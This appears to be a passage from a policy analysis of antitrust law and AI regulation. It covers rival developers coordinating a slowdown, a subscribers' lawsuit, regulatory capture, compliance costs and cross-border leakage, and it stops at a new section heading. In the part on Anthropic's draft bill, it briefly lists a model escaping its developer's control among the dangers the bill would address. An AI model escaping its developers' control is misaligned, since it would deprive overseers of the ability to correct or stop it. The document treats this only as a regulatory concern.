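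Anthropic and OpenAI could jointly ask Congress to require a 90-day wait before developers may use a new model to help build its successor, even if the wait hurt smaller developers. But they could not safely agree to observe the wait while Congress decided.

Rival companies also could not legally stop work together to put pressure on Congress. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants collectively refused new cases until the city raised their fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that their boycott was automatically illegal, although its purpose was to change public policy. Efforts to influence private standards can also fall outside the legal protection for lobbying. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The court refused to treat this as lobbying,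 even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

Official encouragement doesn't make such an agreement legal either. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. Neither the New York lawmakers' letter urging developers to coordinate nor the president's signature on the White House Accord would therefore protect an agreement to slow down.

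### Amodei's request and the officials' replies

Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his September essay. He wrote that the government need not take part in talks between developers but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver to talk is much narrower than permission to adopt a limit. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) nevertheless describes the request as a waiver for discussing joint limits on pace. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

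Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI would welcome a consistent federal framework but didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin work, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. He had a point about evaluators, whom each company can invite by itself, but a common speed limit would require an agreement among rivals.

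Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the harshest official response: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies wanted barriers to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, he thought existing law left enough room for safety work and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

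Two former Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products and make no exception for AI.

In these statements, officials from both administrations agreed that developers can share information about threats, but none of them said that developers could agree on a slower pace. Kanter's second point applies better to defects that one company can fix than to shared risk.

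### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals the day he published them. They also cite the July statement by employees of several developers.

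According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety by itself, and that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. They object only to a private agreement, which is the same distinction the law makes.

An agreement to slow down will be difficult to prove from the public statements alone. The four leaders endorsed a general idea, but their replies named no common speed, threshold or date. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, beyond the fact that competitors acted alike. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which may be hard because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in the 11 weeks after the statements.

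The plaintiffs could still find better evidence in the companies' private communications. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The plaintiffs' lawyers would want to know what else the companies discussed, although working together on risks is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

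The latest reported ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether one would be illegal. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let the company split off.

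Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Suppose a joint pause reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for 10 million people over six months. Subscribers would lose $120 million, the tripled damages would be $360 million, and each defendant could be liable for the whole sum. The largest developers could afford that, but Felstead expects their lawyers to worry about years of litigation, further class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to prosecute.

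### Is safety a pretext?

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies suspect that the exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, explains how this could happen without any agreement on speed. A company that helps set the safety threshold for a class of models also influences when a competitor's model can pass it.

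The European Commission's 2021 decision against German carmakers raises a further worry, that companies can collude to make their products less safe. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group all cleaned their cars' exhaust with AdBlue, a urea solution carried in a separate tank. Using more AdBlue can remove more pollution, but it requires either a larger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills.

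For more than five years, until 2014, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler discussed exhaust-cleaning technology at regular meetings and coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges. They assured each other that none would compete by cleaning its exhaust better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of customers.

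AI developers could do something similar if they agreed on a standard set of tests, or a standard share of compute for safety, and assured each other that nobody would do more. This would stop the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, in which companies compete to be safer. A joint standard is less dangerous if it sets a minimum and leaves every developer free to exceed it. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks.

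The case doesn't show that a joint pause would be a pretext, because the carmakers limited a technology that reduced harm, while a pause would limit the technology that causes it. But in both cases, companies privately decide how much of something valuable the public gets, and outsiders can't easily check their reasons.

A US waiver wouldn't be enough for companies that sell worldwide. The EU treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", a description that fits a pause quite well. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restrictions are indispensable and leave substantial competition in place. An agreement to delay progress would not easily meet these conditions.

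Supporters of an exemption reply that the present law also does harm. Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason why developers don't work together on security or give each other enough time to vet new models. Felstead notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, and suggests that legal caution may have been the reason. But Woodward said on 17 September that no developer had asked his office for a meeting, which would be surprising if antitrust law were the main obstacle.

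### Guidance, exemptions and a binding law

Developers could get legal protection in several ways:

| Route | What companies would gain | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A clearer idea of what federal enforcers will tolerate | Private and state lawsuits |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Private and state lawsuits |
| Amended research law | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Whether a court finds the benefits large enough |
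| Exemption for joint delays | A defence in antitrust cases | Whether the company can prove that it qualifies |
| Binding law | A legal duty to stop, so no agreement among rivals | Whether Congress will pass one |

Federal guidance on this question is out of date. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not published one by July, according to aicentral. In September Woodward said that the administration was considering whether to update a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats. That statement covers technical details such as signs of an attack, so it would help developers warn each other about a dangerous model but wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement on release dates.

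Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia also oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

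The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint ventures under the rule of reason and can reduce triple damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the act to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if they are temporary and open to review.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a stronger exemption. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) covers coordinated delays or limits on AI development and training, as well as information sharing. Companies would first have to send the Assistant Attorney General a written notice describing the security risk and the scope of the restriction. According to a trade association's statement published by the Office of Senator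 Banks (2026), the risks the bill addresses include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and foreign adversaries.

This bill could legalise the pausing agreement in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. It gives companies an affirmative defence, so subscribers could still sue, and the companies would have to show in court that they met the conditions. Requiring notice also gives an official less control than requiring approval would. A version that Representative Bob Latta submitted to the House Rules Committee in June would also require notice to the FTC.

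Neither route through Congress had produced a law by the beginning of December. The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026) and will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026), but in July the Senate failed to open debate on its version of that bill. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was also due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

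Felstead considers a binding law the cleanest solution, though also the least likely one soon. One of the Chamber's experts also prefers a law, arguing that developers have already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public, so an exemption would give more freedom to companies that need rules. Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft safety bill in the autumn, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Its rivals could lawfully lobby for it too. Under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a dangerous model, at the Commerce Department's request, so developers would not decide among themselves when to stop.

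## Do national rules favour large developers?

A law that requires every developer in a country to slow down avoids the antitrust problem, but it can still weaken competition if compliance costs small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. American state laws on frontier AI mostly exempt small companies and cost the largest ones very little, so they probably don't change competition much. The stricter rules that Amodei proposed in November 2026 could change it a lot, and who benefits will depend on details that Congress has yet to settle.

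### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A developer has to write a safety framework, test its model and pay lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose that this work costs $5 million a year:

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
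|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company would probably go out of business or never start, while the expense would barely affect the largest. With an exemption, the smallest company has a slight cost advantage over both competitors. The exemption does not help the company with $600 million, whose burden is still 83 times as heavy as the largest company's. A threshold therefore protects start-ups better than it protects the medium-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders soon.

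Thresholds can also discourage growth. In France, many labour regulations begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many French companies just below that number. An AI developer is unlikely to turn away customers to save $5 million, but it might stay below a threshold to avoid delaying its models by months.

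Official estimates for other digital rules put the cost per employee higher for small companies than for large ones. For California's consumer privacy law, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research (2019) estimated initial compliance costs of $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee for a company of ten and $400 for a company of 5,000.

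The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, to have a quality management system. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The estimates don't cover frontier models, which need much more expensive tests. But a frontier developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend only 0.2 percent of it on compliance, even if compliance cost $100 million a year.

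### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry as a rule acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can do things that companies can't, such as paying subsidies out of taxes, keeping out new competitors, suppressing substitute products and fixing prices. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to get these favours, and can offer politicians votes and money in return, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

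Stigler's theory explains why a rule might come to serve the industry, but it doesn't establish whether a particular rule does. The airline board decided who could enter the market. The state laws don't require a licence to train an AI model, so they give established developers no comparable way to keep others out. A power to block training would come closer to providing one.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a subtler method in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals charge higher prices or produce less, which lets the company raise its own price. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost. The coal companies that asked for a minimum wage in the 1965 antitrust case may have had this in mind, since a higher wage raises costs more at mines that rely on manual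 labour than at mines that rely on machines.

Suppose a leading developer has 10 million subscribers, a smaller rival has 1 million, and a new rule costs each of them $100 million a year. This is $10 per subscriber for the leader and $100 for the rival. If the rival raises its annual price by $100, the leader might be able to raise its own by $30 without losing any subscribers. The leader would then collect an extra $300 million a year, leaving it $200 million better off after compliance costs, while both companies' subscribers would pay more.

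If the law exempts the rival, the rival has no reason to raise its price. The leader then probably can't raise its own price either, so it loses the $100 million. A leader that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would ask for a low threshold or none, so the threshold it asks for is a useful test of its motives.

### What the existing laws require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to document how the model works and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of computing). California and New York set the threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test for most duties.

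| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOPs on the EU market, whatever their revenue | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
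| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois passed the third state law, SB 315, in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic supported all three, according to Amodei's June essay, because he thought regulators should learn what the risks were before writing stricter rules.

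Developers pay for their own compliance under each of these laws, and taxpayers fund at least some of the enforcement. New York can also charge developers fees to support its new oversight office. Under California's law, frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a safety framework, but they must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

None of these laws caps how fast or how far a company may develop AI. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it. California and New York mainly require disclosure, although a company that publishes a safety framework must also follow it. A promise to pause could become enforceable if it were part of that framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the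 new version and its reasons. The EU goes furthest, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market, but the developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

The penalties differ more than the duties do. California's $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so it matters mostly for the bad publicity. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. Because the EU has no revenue test, a small company with a large enough model has the same main duties as Google, unless it convinces the Commission that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

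### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The AI laws are too new for economists to tell how they affect competition. Economists have better evidence on the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and restricts how organisations collect and use personal data.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most in relative share.

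Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. The effect lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore strong evidence that a rule can quickly shift business to the largest companies, but much weaker evidence that the shift is permanent.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman compare investment in young EU and American technology companies before and after the law took effect. A 2018 version of the paper estimated that the EU had 17.6 percent fewer deals each week than it would have had without the law, and that the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller. The data covered only the first few months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce it. If some of them moved their money from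 Europe to the United States, the comparison also counts that money twice, as a European loss and as an American gain.

Research on smartphone apps over a longer period reached a similar conclusion. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed millions of apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of them to the GDPR and finds that the number of new apps fell by half.

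These results don't carry over directly to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including the smallest, while the state AI laws cover a handful of very large companies. The GDPR also restricted the use of data that many vendors needed to earn money, whereas the AI laws mostly require paperwork and tests. And frontier AI development was already concentrated among a few companies before any of the AI laws existed.

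Even so, the vendor study suggests how small AI developers could lose business despite an exemption. A website can get into legal trouble for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it has reason to choose vendors it trusts to comply. Similarly, a hospital or bank might insist on a model that has passed the audits required of frontier developers. A start-up would then have to pay for an audit the law doesn't require of it, or lose the customer. If buyers behave like this, a threshold protects small developers less than the cost table suggests.

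### The five principles of November 2026

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that would go well beyond disclosure. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative site, summarises its five principles in some detail:

1. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of a new model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
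2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for much the same dangers as in Amodei's June proposal. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.
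5. An agency would set thresholds of capability and the safety requirements that go with them. It could block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no immediate danger.

The first three principles mostly require money and staff, which large developers can easily provide. They are also easy to satisfy on paper. Mowshowitz supports them but can't see how a law could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find difficult to game. The last two principles impose delays, which the company with the most capable model can't avoid by spending more money.

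Diario TI reports that Amodei proposes no specific values for the capability thresholds. He wants the law to leave developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a stricter proposal, a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would remove the prize that Gan's developers race for, and the companies closest to winning it would lose most. Amodei rejects even a temporary pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

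### Whether a speed limit would hurt the leader

Defenders of Amodei's plan can argue that a speed limit would burden Anthropic and OpenAI more than anyone else. These two companies have the most capable models, so they gain the most from using them for research. A start-up with a weaker model wouldn't have to wait at all.

That defence depends on how the law defines a more capable model. Suppose company A finishes a new model on day 0, company B finishes an equally good one on day 90, and the waiting period is 90 days. If the law made a company wait whenever it improved on its own previous model, A could use its model for research from day 90 and B from day 180. Both would lose 90 days, and A would keep its lead.

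Alternatively, the law could apply only to a model that is better than anything else in the industry. A would still wait until day 90. B's model would only match A's, so B could use it as soon as it was finished, also on day 90, and A would lose its lead in automated research. Both versions delay the leader equally, but the first preserves the order of the companies while the second helps followers catch up.

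Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the second version. If Anthropic lobbied Congress for the first version instead, critics would have better grounds to accuse it of protecting its position. But the first version also slows the industry more, because models that don't advance the frontier must wait too, so a safety advocate could sincerely prefer it.

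Capability thresholds raise a similar problem. The leading developer reaches each threshold first and has to do the safety research needed to pass it, while followers can copy whatever it publishes. But a company with a large safety staff may meet the requirements sooner than its rivals, especially if regulators base those requirements on its existing practices. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's experience will help lawmakers see how pacing could work. Its rivals could reasonably worry about having to copy methods designed for Anthropic.

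### The draft bill and its compute threshold

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in the autumn, and Politico published it on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it classified any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as a frontier model. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He repeated the criticism on the day of Amodei's November essay. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he made the fixed-cost argument that well-funded developers could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

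The best frontier models now use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the draft's threshold. A rough calculation shows what this means for a start-up. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run costs about:

| Training compute | Cost of chips | Where the line appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | $14 million | EU AI Act; Anthropic's draft bill |
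| 10²⁶ FLOPs | $140 million | California and New York |
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | $1.4 billion | Roughly today's frontier |

Very few of the many start-ups that can raise $14 million can raise $1.4 billion. The cost of crossing a fixed compute threshold falls as chips improve, so the threshold covers more companies each year unless someone updates it. Sacks is right that 10²⁵ is a poor definition of the frontier in late 2026.

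But a compute threshold alone doesn't show which companies a law covers. Anthropic's June framework, as Baker Botts explain, applied only to companies that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the revenue or spending test, a start-up could cross 10²⁵ FLOPs and remain exempt. A bill without that test would raise small rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman describe. Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". "Disproportionately" leaves room for some duties on smaller companies, so Congress could best answer Sacks by writing the test into the law.

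### The opposite charge, that the bill is too weak

Safety advocates criticised the same draft for being too easy on large developers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

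*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim, a journalist, prefers the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay the evaluators who check them, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

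Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. He said the damage threshold came from California law and promised to give states a larger role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the government needs to be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. He sees the high bar for stopping a model as a sign that Anthropic put its business interests first.

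Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. A law with a low threshold and weak powers would give small companies new paperwork and leave the largest free to release almost anything. It would also replace state laws that might have become stricter. Such a law would suit the leading developers better than a strong law or no law, and it is the version of regulatory capture that Stigler's theory would predict.

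In his November essay, Amodei now supports a power to block models before any danger is imminent, and a federal law that lets states set stricter rules. These changes would mostly constrain Anthropic and its closest rivals, which counts against the charge that he wants rules only for others. A revised bill would be better evidence, because Anthropic's September essay was also considerably stricter than the draft its lobbyists were circulating a month later.

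### Who watches the regulator

Regulators with strong powers can also be captured. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker). He thinks that when rules apply to companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies end up writing the rules and keeping others out. His argument is strongest against the fifth principle, because an agency that chooses the thresholds can decide which company's next model goes ahead. In June Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the effectiveness of such a general safeguard depends on the procedure for enforcing it.

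Hot Air also accuses the organisations able to evaluate frontier models of having such close financial and social ties to Anthropic that they aren't independent. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and many of them know each other, so Anthropic's rivals have reason to want a say in who inspects them. But METR, the best-known evaluator, publicly disputed whether Anthropic's models were still below one of the company's own danger thresholds, which is evidence against the stronger claim that evaluators simply do what Anthropic wants. The November essay proposes government licensing, which the October draft lacked. Licensing would reduce the problem if the agency chose the evaluators and paid them from a common fee.

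Large developers also have advantages when there is no law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. A start-up would struggle to get that kind of access to officials. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would promote competition as well as require safety tests, because rules for a few frontier companies wouldn't affect the market power of the cloud providers, app stores and search engines through which people reach AI.

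## What happens when one country limits its developers first?

A country that limits AI development before others do may lose business, and perhaps its technological lead, to countries that don't. How much it loses depends partly on whether its law regulates how companies develop AI or what they sell. For the United States, it also depends on how far behind China is. Most estimates from 2026 put China's best public models about six to eight months behind America's. A lead of that size could be long enough for the waiting period that Amodei wants from Congress, but not for the extra year or two he hopes to spend on safety.

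### Rules on development and rules on sale

A development rule applies to work done in a place. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size in the United States, the ban would cover a developer in San Francisco even if all its customers were in Japan. The developer could avoid the ban by training its models abroad. A market-access rule applies to what companies sell in a place, regardless of where they made it. The EU's AI Act is mainly of this kind, so OpenAI has to comply with it to sell an American-trained model in France.

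| Does the rule apply to... | Development rule | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| a home developer's sales at home? | Yes | Yes |
| a home developer's sales abroad? | Yes | No |
| a foreign developer's sales in the country? | No | Yes |
| a foreign developer's sales elsewhere? | No | No |

A development rule burdens only domestic developers, and foreign rivals can take their customers in every market. A market-access rule applies equally to everyone selling in the country, but it has a larger effect on a company that earns most of its income there, such as the French developer Mistral in Europe. A foreign company can also decide that selling there isn't worthwhile, which leaves the country's customers without its products.

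Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is a development rule because it restricts what a company does with a model internally. Congress could try to extend it to foreign developers by closing the American market to any that skipped the wait. The EU similarly charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. But inspectors can measure a steel mill's emissions far more easily than they can find out how a Chinese developer used an unreleased model.

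Many Chinese developers also give away their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so there may be no sale to block. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a report that Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, and that DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens had experimented with Chinese models.

### When development or customers move away

A development rule causes leakage if a company has somewhere suitable to go and would save more by escaping the rule than it would spend on moving. AI training can be easy to move. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there, then fly home with it.

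Frontier training is harder to move because it needs so much compute. The United States has 74 percent of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Kumari cites, and the US government could block exports of the chips needed for training. American developers would therefore struggle to avoid an American rule by moving abroad, while a European rule on development would be much easier to avoid.

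Leakage can also happen without anyone moving. If a rule delayed American releases, some customers would switch to Chinese models. Kumari cites data from the measurement platform Larridin suggesting that Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost. American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks, so customers would probably switch for routine work first.

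### What carbon limits did to trade

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for most rich countries but none for developing countries such as China. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr calculated how much carbon dioxide was emitted to make the goods that 40 countries traded with each other between 1995 and 2007, including the goods' parts and materials. They then checked whether the emissions from making a country's imports rose once it had accepted a limit and its trading partner had not, allowing for lasting differences between pairs of countries.

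Countries with emission limits imported about 8 percent more carbon from countries without them, and their imports became about 3 percent more carbon-intensive. The 8 percent is the increase in imported carbon, not the share of emission cuts that leaked abroad.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), found a more discouraging result. Emissions inside the countries with limits fell by about 7 percent, but the emissions caused by everything their residents consumed did not. Countries that already expected to cut emissions may have been more willing to accept a limit, which would distort a simple comparison. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto, because membership reflects a general willingness to join treaties but has no obvious direct effect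 on emissions.

In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019), by contrast, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan compared trade before and after Europe's carbon market opened in 2005. They found no evidence that sectors with higher carbon costs lost production to other countries. Carbon permits were cheap for most of the period they studied, and governments gave many of them to manufacturers for free.

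Leakage therefore seems to depend heavily on how much a rule costs to follow. The American state AI laws cost the largest developers so little that they are unlikely to drive anyone abroad. A speed limit on automated research would cost much more, so the Kyoto results are a better guide to the leakage it might cause.

### When a large market's rule spreads

Strict rules can also spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because companies often apply EU rules to their products worldwide. They may then ask their own governments to impose the same rules on local competitors. Bradford gives five conditions, which frontier AI meets only in part:

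- The market must be too large to abandon. The EU has about 450 million consumers, whom few global AI companies would give up permanently.
- The regulator must have the expertise and power to enforce its rules. The EU can impose large fines, but it competes with developers for people who can test frontier models.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, as the AI Act is in most respects compared with American state laws.
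- The rules must target something that can't easily move. Consumers stay in Europe, but a developer can train its models elsewhere.
- Making a separate version for one market must be impractical or too expensive. Few companies would train a frontier model twice, but any company can release the same model on different dates.

The last condition makes the Brussels effect more useful for safety testing than for pacing. A company that improves a model's safety to satisfy Europe will probably sell the improved model everywhere. If Europe required a 90-day wait before release, the company could still sell the model to Americans immediately, so only Europeans would wait.

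Some foreign developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not all of them accepted the whole code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, although they develop most of their models outside the EU. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have already delayed several AI products in the EU:

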